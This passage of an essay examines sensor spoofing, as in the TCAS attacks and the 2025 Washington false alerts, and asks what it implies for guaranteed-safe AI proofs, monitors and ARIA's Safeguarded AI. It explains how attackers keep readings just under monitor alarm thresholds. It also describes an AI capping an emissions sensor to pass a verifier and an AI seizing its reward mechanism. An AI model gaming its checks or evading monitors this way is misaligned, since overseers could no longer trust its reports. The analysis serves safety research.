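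For *On a Collision Course* (2024), Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues built a system that could reply 28 microseconds early, which let it make a false aircraft appear at zero distance from any real aircraft within 4.2 km. Even an instant reply would extend this range only to 19.2 km. They tested the system on certified TCAS equipment in a laboratory that let no signals escape. In 25 runs, a false aircraft approached from 12 nautical miles away, and its displayed distance was typically within 125 meters of the intended distance. In another 200 runs, they placed a stationary false aircraft very close, and a resolution advisory followed within 20 seconds.

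Longo and colleagues estimate an 80 percent chance of triggering a resolution advisory in the 16 seconds an airliner takes to fly 4.2 km at cruising speed. But an airliner at cruising altitude is about 10 km up, so a transmitter on the ground could not make the false aircraft appear at zero distance. Aircraft near airports are lower and slower, which makes them easier targets. The laboratory also had no other traffic on the frequency. A real attacker would need a powerful transmitter and would have to know the target's position precisely.

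Another attack used a message to put the equipment into a mode that issues no resolution advisories. Draft standards for ACAS X happen to avoid this weakness because their calculations do not use the setting involved. False aircraft remain a danger, and Longo and colleagues cite simulations in which attacks using them succeeded against ACAS X in 44 to 79 percent of cases, with an average altitude deviation of 590 feet.

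The manufacturers who replied to Longo and colleagues accepted the findings but planned no action, because the attacks work on any equipment that follows the standard. In its January advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) offered no remedy for the false-aircraft flaw and judged it unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory.

### The alerts near Washington

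Less than six weeks later, on 1 March 2025, pilots approaching Reagan National Airport received TCAS alerts about an aircraft that nobody could see. Air traffic controllers knew of no traffic there. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the events from radio recordings and the affected aircraft's own broadcasts. Over three hours, ten aircraft received alerts. Eight received resolution advisories, and three of those broke off their landings. Two pilots reported orders to descend, one of them at about 1,200 feet.

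The false aircraft almost always appeared at the same altitude, typically 0.2 nautical miles away. If the replies had come from a fixed transmitter answering at the normal speed, circles drawn around each airliner at the measured distances would have met at one point. They did not, so Longo and colleagues infer that a transmitter on the ground was answering early. In the laboratory, they reproduced the effect using the older transponder format recorded that day, making a false aircraft appear 1.9 km closer than its source.

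They regard the events as consistent with a deliberate attack, but the FAA gave a different explanation. House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) wrote in a letter to two cabinet secretaries that the FAA's spectrum analysis had traced the alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment, operated outside agreed limits and without notice. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns* reports that the FAA's acting head confirmed at a hearing that the Navy had used the same frequency band as TCAS despite an earlier warning. *Flying* reports that the Secret Service denied testing any drone system in the area that day. The FAA's account still stood eleven months later in Shepardson's *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* (2026).

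The FAA's measurements are the best evidence of where the signals came from, and they point to a government agency rather than a criminal. The reconstruction is better evidence of what the signals did. Longo and colleagues acknowledge that both could be right, since counter-drone equipment could in principle broadcast false aircraft to keep others away. Nobody has publicly explained why the equipment produced such a consistent false aircraft. Either way, a single source misled eight collision-avoidance systems in one morning.

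### What HACMS proved

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) to test whether formal verification could protect vehicles from hackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the first test vehicle, a commercial quadcopter. Hired attackers, known as the Red Team, first broke into the original version, cutting off its operator in flight and taking control.

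The researchers then rewrote much of the software and proved three properties of the whole system:

- The software is memory-safe, which rules out a large family of attacks that make a program read or overwrite the wrong part of its memory.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks authentication.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

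The Red Team returned for six weeks with the complete source code and design documents. It tried to disrupt the quadcopter wirelessly but failed to hack in.

The program went on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) describes its two computers. The mission computer handled communication and ran seL4, an operating-system core with a machine-checked proof that it keeps programs separate. The flight computer ran a commercial operating system without such a proof, which the team accepted because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. Quanta Magazine (2016) reports that the Red Team again had six weeks, and more access to the network than a real attacker could expect, but could not disrupt the helicopter.

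These guarantees did not cover false sensor signals. Fisher and colleagues limit their paper to security problems caused by programming errors, HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct, and none of the three properties concerns whether sensor readings are true. If an authorized operator sends the quadcopter to a waypoint while someone spoofs its satellite receiver, the quadcopter can accept the valid command and fly to the wrong place while satisfying all three properties.

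Isolating the flight computer has the same limit. A flight computer receives outside input through its sensors as well as its data links, and seL4 controls only the data links. Cofer and colleagues also generated memory-safe state-estimation code for the quadcopter, but memory safety does not correct false sensor readings.

HACMS achieved what it set out to do. A software exploit can give an attacker remote control of many vehicles at once, whereas the magnetic and acoustic attacks need equipment close to each sensor. Removing the easier route first makes sense, but we can infer little about spoofing from the Red Team's failure.

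### Attacks that leave no trace

Some false signals are undetectable even in principle. In 2013, Fabio Pasqualetti, Florian Dörfler and Francesco Bullo showed when this happens in linear systems without noise. An attack is undetectable if it produces exactly the readings that the system could have produced with no attack, perhaps from a different starting state.

Suppose a car travels at a constant 20 m/s, and its satellite receiver supplies both position and speed. From the start, an attacker adds 1 m/s to the reported speed and increases the error in the reported position by 1 m every second, so the two readings remain consistent.

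| Time | True position | Reported position | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m | 21 m/s |
| 10 s | 200 m | 210 m | 21 m/s |
| 60 s | 1,200 m | 1,260 m | 21 m/s |

A car that really started at 21 m/s would give the same readings. A sensor on the wheels would expose the attack, because it would still show 20 m/s. Engineers can therefore check in advance whether false readings from only the sensors an attacker could reach could match some normal motion. The secure state estimation methods described earlier go further and try to recover the true state.

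The car's model allows no change of speed, so an attack that began halfway through the trip would show up as a sudden jump from 20 to 21 m/s. Real models have to allow for wind and hills, which makes gradual falsification harder to detect. If the model permits an unexplained acceleration of 0.1 m/s², a false position can drift from the true one by 5 meters in 10 seconds and 180 meters in a minute.

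### Checking readings against a model

A run-time monitor looks for readings that the model does not permit. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives such a monitor from a safety proof:

1. Engineers prove that a controller is safe for a given model of the motion.
2. ModelPlex turns the model into a formula that compares the state before and after each step. If the formula is true, the model permits that step.
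3. While the machine runs, the monitor puts the measured values into the formula. If the result is false, a fallback controller takes over.

ModelPlex also proves that the formula is correct, so a machine that passes the check is behaving as the safety proof assumes, provided the measured values are accurate.

Suppose the braking car from the first section approaches its stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, and a monitor checks the measured distance every tenth of a second. With perfect readings, the distance must fall by 2 m each time, so a fall of 5 m shows that the obstacle is moving or the sensor is wrong. But the engineers allow each reading an error of 2 m, so the difference between two readings can be off by 4 m, and the monitor has to accept a fall of 5 m. A sensor that always reads 15 m too far also passes, because the constant error cancels when one reading is subtracted from the next.

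The monitor also adds the assumption that the fallback controller is safe when started from the machine's true state, even though the sensor readings have just become suspect. Full braking may work as the fallback for a car, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

Many other detectors calculate a residual, the difference between a reading and the value the model predicts, and raise an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold. Choosing the threshold involves a compromise. In the example below, a sensor gives ten readings a second, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 m. The estimator corrects its position estimate by 1 percent of each residual, and the attacker keeps every residual just below the threshold.

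| Alarm threshold | False alarms from noise alone | Unnoticed drift in one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 97 per hour | 18 m |
| 4 m | About 2 per hour | 24 m |
| 5 m | 1 every 2 days | 30 m |
| 6 m | 1 every 19 months | 36 m |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 m removes nearly all the false alarms and lets the attacker gain only two-thirds more, but at any of these thresholds the drift continues for as long as the attack does. A detector that adds up residuals over time would detect that they all point the same way, so the attacker would have to use smaller ones. It would also respond to a harmless sensor bias or a small model error. The designers have to assume that they know the noise well enough to distinguish these from an attack, and that some independent measurement will correct a slow drift before it becomes dangerous.

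An attacker may want to trigger an alarm. If a disagreement between sensors shuts off a protection, as it does with MCAS on the modified 737 MAX, an attacker who can disturb one sensor can choose when to remove that protection. The machine must then be safe without it for as long as the attack lasts.

### Authentication and physical checks

Authentication lets a receiver confirm who sent a message. Europe's Galileo satellites, for instance, now add cryptographic data that a forger cannot produce. But a navigation receiver also depends on when signals arrive, and an attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late. Authentication cannot stop the attacks on brakes and gyroscopes, because a magnetic field has no cryptographic signature to check. Other defenses use the physics of the signal or the sensor.

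| Defense | What it makes harder | What the safety argument must now assume |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated messages | Forging a satellite or an aircraft | The keys are secret, and something else checks the timing |
| Measuring the vertical angle of a TCAS reply | Faking an aircraft above from the ground | The attacker has no transmitter at the matching angle |
| Measuring the reply's Doppler shift, which shows how fast the sender is approaching | Faking a fast approach | The attacker cannot imitate the shift |
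| Foam around a gyroscope | Shaking it with sound | No louder source is close enough |
| A second sensor that works differently | Deceiving one sensor alone | The attacker cannot deceive both consistently |

Longo and colleagues consider the angle and Doppler checks the most practical for TCAS, because airlines could add them one aircraft at a time. Authentication would require a new protocol that almost every aircraft would have to adopt. During the transition, TCAS would still have to accept unauthenticated replies from older aircraft, since ignoring a real aircraft could cause a collision. An attacker could therefore pose as an older aircraft.

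## What the cases imply for guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for holding AI systems to safety standards like those regulators apply to aircraft. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family and gave it a common definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that tests alone cannot show that a powerful AI is safe, because testers miss failures and a system may behave differently when it detects a test. They want a quantitative guarantee instead, such as a proof that the system meets its safety requirements or an upper limit on the probability that it violates them.

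### World model, specification and verifier

The guaranteed-safe AI framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier works out whether, or with what probability, the AI meets the specification within the model. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather, other road users and the rest of the car, and the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules.

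Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what effects those outputs have. The ten ACAS Xu properties had this limitation, because they constrained the advisories without showing that the aircraft stay apart.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the co-authors, had made stronger claims in 2023. They called provable safety the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts at almost any task. They reasoned that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. They proposed hardware that would not run any program without a safety proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argued that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

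### Where the sensors enter

The formal definition in the 2024 paper treats a world model as a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

where S is the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. Given a state and an action, the model returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. The AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, receives only past observations and actions. It never receives the state itself.

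The sensor assumption is therefore the part of m that describes which observations can accompany which states. In Parnas and Madey's terms, m combines IN, NAT and OUT in a single function. Because m returns a set of distributions, engineers can leave some things unspecified. They could give a vane a one in 100,000 chance of a false reading, or let a faulty vane report anything.

Dalrymple and colleagues say little about how to justify this part of the model. They acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because safety also depends on the current state of the world, which someone has to infer from observations. They also rank world models by the safety they would provide, from level 0 (no model) to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. They suggest modelling sensors at level 5 but don't explain how.

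Taken literally, that would mean proving safety whatever the sensors report. The braking car from the first section could not meet this standard. If its sensor can read 100 m at any true distance, no rule based on the reading can guarantee that the car stops in time, so the car is safe only if it never sets off. The intended meaning may be only that sensors, as engineered devices, deserve the most rigorous treatment available.

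In Tegmark and Omohundro's more specific proposal, each sensor would come with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Larger systems would be built from these parts, with proofs at every level.

### Testing the argument

The earlier cases suggest an argument about what these guarantees can achieve:

1. The guarantee holds relative to a world model.
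2. The AI learns the state of the world through sensors.
3. Whether the readings match the world as the model assumes is an empirical question.
4. The assurance about the real world is therefore no stronger than the evidence on that question.

The first step is true by definition, because the verifier works only from the policy and the model.

The second has exceptions, since some useful limits hold whatever the sensors report. Boeing's 2.5-degree cap on an MCAS command is one, and restricting a DNA synthesizer to an approved list of sequences would be another. But some limits depend on sensors more than they appear to. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that are provably geofenced or time-limited. Such a chip needs a reading of its location or the time, and a spoofer can falsify either one if it comes from satellites.

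Tegmark and Omohundro's sensors would weaken the third step, because a proof from physics would replace some of the testing. But the proof would apply only to a device built and installed as drawn, so it would not have covered the miscalibrated vane on Lion Air 610 or the Superjet's sensors, which were mounted on swapped plates. It would also cover only the physical influences that engineers included, and an engineer who left out sound would miss the attack on drone gyroscopes. The proof would still help, because checking that a device matches its drawing is usually easier than measuring how often it fails.

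The fourth step goes too far, because a false reading does not always cause harm. Let δ be the proven limit on the probability of harm while the sensor assumption holds, ε the probability that the assumption fails, and h the probability of harm when it does. Then

P(harm) ≤ δ + ε × h

Suppose δ is 10⁻⁹ per hour, ε is 10⁻⁵ and every sensor failure causes harm, so h is 1. The total is just over 10⁻⁵, and a proof that made δ a thousand times smaller would hardly change it. If a fallback prevents harm in 99 of 100 sensor failures, the total drops to about 10⁻⁷. Boeing's case for MCAS relied on pilots as the fallback, and Boeing greatly underestimated h.

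The assurance is therefore limited by the evidence about how often the sensors are wrong and what happens when they are. A proof can help with the second question, but only for the kinds of sensor failure it covers.

Such evidence takes a long time to collect. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 percent chance of passing this test. Ruling out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the result might stop applying if human drivers became more aggressive around autonomous cars.

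### Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and the replies

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson objects more broadly that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has proved that any machine will behave well in the physical world. Engineers formally checked the logic of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this proved nothing about the landing.

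Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious AI threats, because they involve human bodies and minds. Even with a good model, we would lack the data to initialize it. A recent map of one cubic millimeter of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Finally, he asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the guaranteed-safe AI framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly which threats matter and why a system would or wouldn't be vulnerable to them.

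Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model can be correct without being exact. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50, which requires far less data than predicting the temperature itself. This answers Dickson's demand for complete data, but the limit of 50 still needs evidence. The braking example also relied on a bound rather than an exact value, and the car crashed when the error exceeded 2 m.

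Ammann and her co-authors also reply that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down for others to challenge. That is a real advantage. Information about MCAS was spread over so many documents that the FAA's specialists never had a full picture of it. Writing an assumption down doesn't test it, though. Airbus's safety assessment for the A330 listed the relevant danger but missed the fault that caused the Qantas dive.

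Another reply in the 2024 paper is less convincing. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to guarantee safety. But a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might choose, not just the one working plan it would need to cause harm.

### What the remedies cost

Engineers can include sensor failure in the world model and require safety despite it. A model that let a faulty sensor output any value could have exposed the A330's flaw. But the model may then allow so many possibilities that no useful action is provably safe. A 5 percent position error was enough to invalidate the proof for HorizontalCAS. In a comment under Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful models this cautious are feasible. In the simulated chase between two vehicles,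 the estimation-aware filter prevented most collisions but took over in nearly every run, which suggests a less extreme answer.

Another option is to report a probability. Martinez Suñe, a formal verification researcher, points out that the framework does not depend on a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for including doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a policy is proven safe in it for n steps, the policy is safe in reality with a probability of at least

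(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, this gives 99.6 percent for one hour and 96.5 percent for ten. Meeting aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures would require an ε below 3 × 10⁻¹³. The A330's air data units had run for 128 million hours by the time of the Qantas investigation. Even if they had never failed, those hours would have shown with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 7 × 10⁻¹² per second.

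The 2024 paper suggests lowering the figure by combining cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. As with redundant vanes, the benefit depends on how often a common cause, such as fog, affects several sensors at once. If an attacker causes the failures, there may be no meaningful failure rate to use in the calculation.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a backup if observations contradict the model. Such a monitor misses false readings that fit the model. Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but goes too far in saying it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", because a conditional guarantee gives engineers a reason to check that its conditions hold. But if safety depends on the monitor, the stated probability has to account for failures the monitor would miss.

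The backup has assumptions of its own. Ammann describes an arrangement called black-box simplex, in which an advanced controller may act only while a simpler one could still bring the system back to safety. The verifier needs to look just two steps ahead:

1. Predict where the system will be after two more steps under the advanced controller.
2. Check that the simple controller could still recover from there.
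3. If it could not, hand over to the simple controller at the next step.

For the braking car, the simple controller would apply full braking. With accurate readings, the car would switch to that controller in time. If the readings overstated the distance by 15 m, it would start braking with only about 30 m left and hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s. The check fails because it uses the same false distance as the advanced controller.

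Some fallbacks need no sensors. A planning program can decline to answer, and a robot arm that holds nothing dangerous can often stop. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that a moving car's controller cannot simply shut down.

They also suggest approving an AI's actions for a limited period and verifying the AI again before it continues. This limits errors that grow with time, such as an altitude estimate that drifts because the climb rate is slightly wrong, but it doesn't correct the error from a vane that is already 20 degrees off when the period begins.

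The remaining option is to apply the method only where the assumptions are easy to support. Ammann excludes chatbots, because language is too open-ended for safety to be defined formally, and considers power grids and supply chains more suitable. For viruses, Dickson argued that predicting harm would mean simulating a whole human body. Ammann instead proposes checking only whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. She accepts that this check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

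Omohundro, replying to Hatfield-Dodds in the comments, says that he and Tegmark never meant DNA synthesizers to work out which sequences are harmless. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This leaves the hard biological judgment to the board, which makes the proof far easier.

### Safeguarded AI turns to software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing these ideas in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched in 2024. Its original goals were to use advanced AI in business and safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

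In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that training specialized models for the programme no longer seemed worthwhile. The programme would instead build tools for checking a wider range of systems, including software and hardware, and no longer concentrate on controlling physical machines. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, though existing projects would run to completion.

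Ammann took over as director. In her May 2026 thesis for the programme, she puts cybersecurity first and describes international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. ARIA has since funded eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, and the programme is due to end in 2027.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for these projects, limits them to "pure cyber", which it defines as operations carried out by "sending bits through wires". It excludes physical side channels, misconfigured systems and compromised suppliers. A proof that no network message can make a firewall run an attacker's code holds whether or not the message is true, so it avoids most of the problem of trusting sensors.

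ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to the difficulty of trusting sensors. Still, success in cybersecurity would be weak evidence that the method works for machines that rely on sensors. ARIA also accepts in the call that some trusted assumptions may fail in deployment, so it plans eight-week cycles, each with a week in which a separate team attacks the verified systems.

Physical systems remain a later goal. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes a possible design with a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, all certified together. She also acknowledges a version of Dickson's question about the buyer, writing that outsiders need good reason to believe a proof is about the system in question and not another.

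One existing project studies pharmaceutical supply chains, where stock records largely take the place of sensors. If a record lists 500 vials but the shelf holds 300, a plan proven to meet demand could still leave patients without medicine.

### World models that learn

Nobody can write a complete model of a busy warehouse by hand, so some researchers want AI systems to learn one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda in which an agent would learn a model that a verifier can analyze, check its plans against that model, and keep measuring how far the model departs from the real environment.

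In his example, a delivery robot has trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. It finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but only because the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data.

Delgrange acknowledges that current methods cannot do this reliably in open environments. Many need an accurate model of the safety-relevant dynamics from the start, and others don't scale. Existing estimates of a model's error are conservative and often assume that the data will not change, but a learning robot keeps going to new places.

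Better estimates from the robot's own sensors would still miss whatever those sensors cannot detect. Suppose the robot's camera cannot detect the thin forks of a forklift. The model learns to predict images without forks, and its predictions match what the camera records, so only a different sensor or a collision would reveal the error.

*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robots and vehicles that plan with world models. One of its security requirements, state integrity, is that the system's picture of the current world should match reality. Spoofed lidar, false satellite-navigation positions and misleading text in a camera's view can all violate this requirement. A small error in the starting state can then grow as the model predicts further ahead.

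In a "predictive safety illusion", a developer uses a world model to approve actions, and the model is confident but wrong. A false obstacle position would corrupt both the plan and the prediction used to approve it. The braking car's backup fails in the same way, but its formula for stopping distance is easier to inspect than a learned model.

### Where aircraft are a poor guide

An angle-of-attack vane produces one number, and engineers know the physics relating that number to the airflow. They can therefore assume that the reading is within 1 degree of the true angle and test that assumption in a wind tunnel. No single error bound describes how a camera image, which contains millions of numbers, may differ from the scene. For an AI that works from emails and web pages, it is unclear what would count as an accurate reading, because an email can arrive exactly as sent and still contain lies.

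Rich input can also be harder to fake. To fake an obstacle convincingly, an attacker may have to get its shape, shadow and movement right across many frames, whereas faking a vane reading takes one false number. This helps only if the AI checks those details.

Aircraft engineers also have decades of failure records. Developers replace AI systems often, and evidence about one version may not apply to the next. A widely used AI can accumulate operating hours much faster than an airliner, but those hours are useful evidence only if someone notices and records its errors. Turkish Airlines pilots, for example, reported few of the false heights their altimeters showed.

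The greatest difference is that nothing rewards a vane for a wrong reading, whereas a system trained to improve a measured result may learn to alter the measurement, which researchers call measurement tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the related concern that an advanced AI system trained on human feedback might maximize its reward by taking control of the reward mechanism.

For example, suppose an AI runs a factory as cheaply as it can while keeping emissions at or below 10 units. Emissions are now at 30. A filter would cost £50,000 and reduce them to 8, while a £10 cap over the sensor would reduce only the reading.

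| What the verifier checks | Install the filter | Cap the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The reading is at most 10 | Passes | Passes |
| Emissions are at most 10, in a model learned only from readings | Passes | Passes |
| Emissions are at most 10, in a model that separates emissions from readings | Passes | Fails |

In the second row, the model has learned that the sensor reads low whenever someone caps it, so it predicts low emissions. The definition of a world model allows for the third row, because an action can affect the state and the observation differently. But someone has to supply that difference, either by writing it into the model or by training the model on independent measurements, such as an inspector's.

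An AI that searches for good plans also makes rare errors in the model more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 10,000 looks safe only because of such an error. A randomly chosen plan is unlikely to be one of them, but a planner that compares 100,000 plans will find about ten, and it will pick one if tampering happens to take little effort. Random sensor faults don't result from such a search, so failure rates from aviation could greatly understate the risk. Spoofing is a closer comparison, although here the attacker would be the system being verified.

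### When proofs become cheap

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

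AI is also getting better at proofs about software. According to ARIA, people needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the operating-system core used in the HACMS helicopter. In a 2025 benchmark, AI models had to write programs with proofs of correctness, and succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in one language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in Lean.

A small, trusted program can check such a proof regardless of how the AI found it. Dalrymple notes that this makes cheating harder, because the proof has to cover every case and not just a set of tests. But unlike the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about a physical system depends on measurements. In the formula δ + ε × h, proofs that are easier to produce can bring δ close to zero, while ε still depends on vanes, cameras and the people who install them. Ammann writes that as proof search grows, trust "concentrates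 into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

Proofs that are easy to produce could still make a system less dependent on its sensors. Engineers could check many more patterns of failure, including repeated short spikes like those on the Qantas flight, and verify the system again whenever new data changed an error bound. If AI found a faster way to analyze HorizontalCAS with sensor error, engineers could try errors of 2, 5 and 10 percent and redesign the system until it was safe at each. They would still need flight data to know which figure to use.
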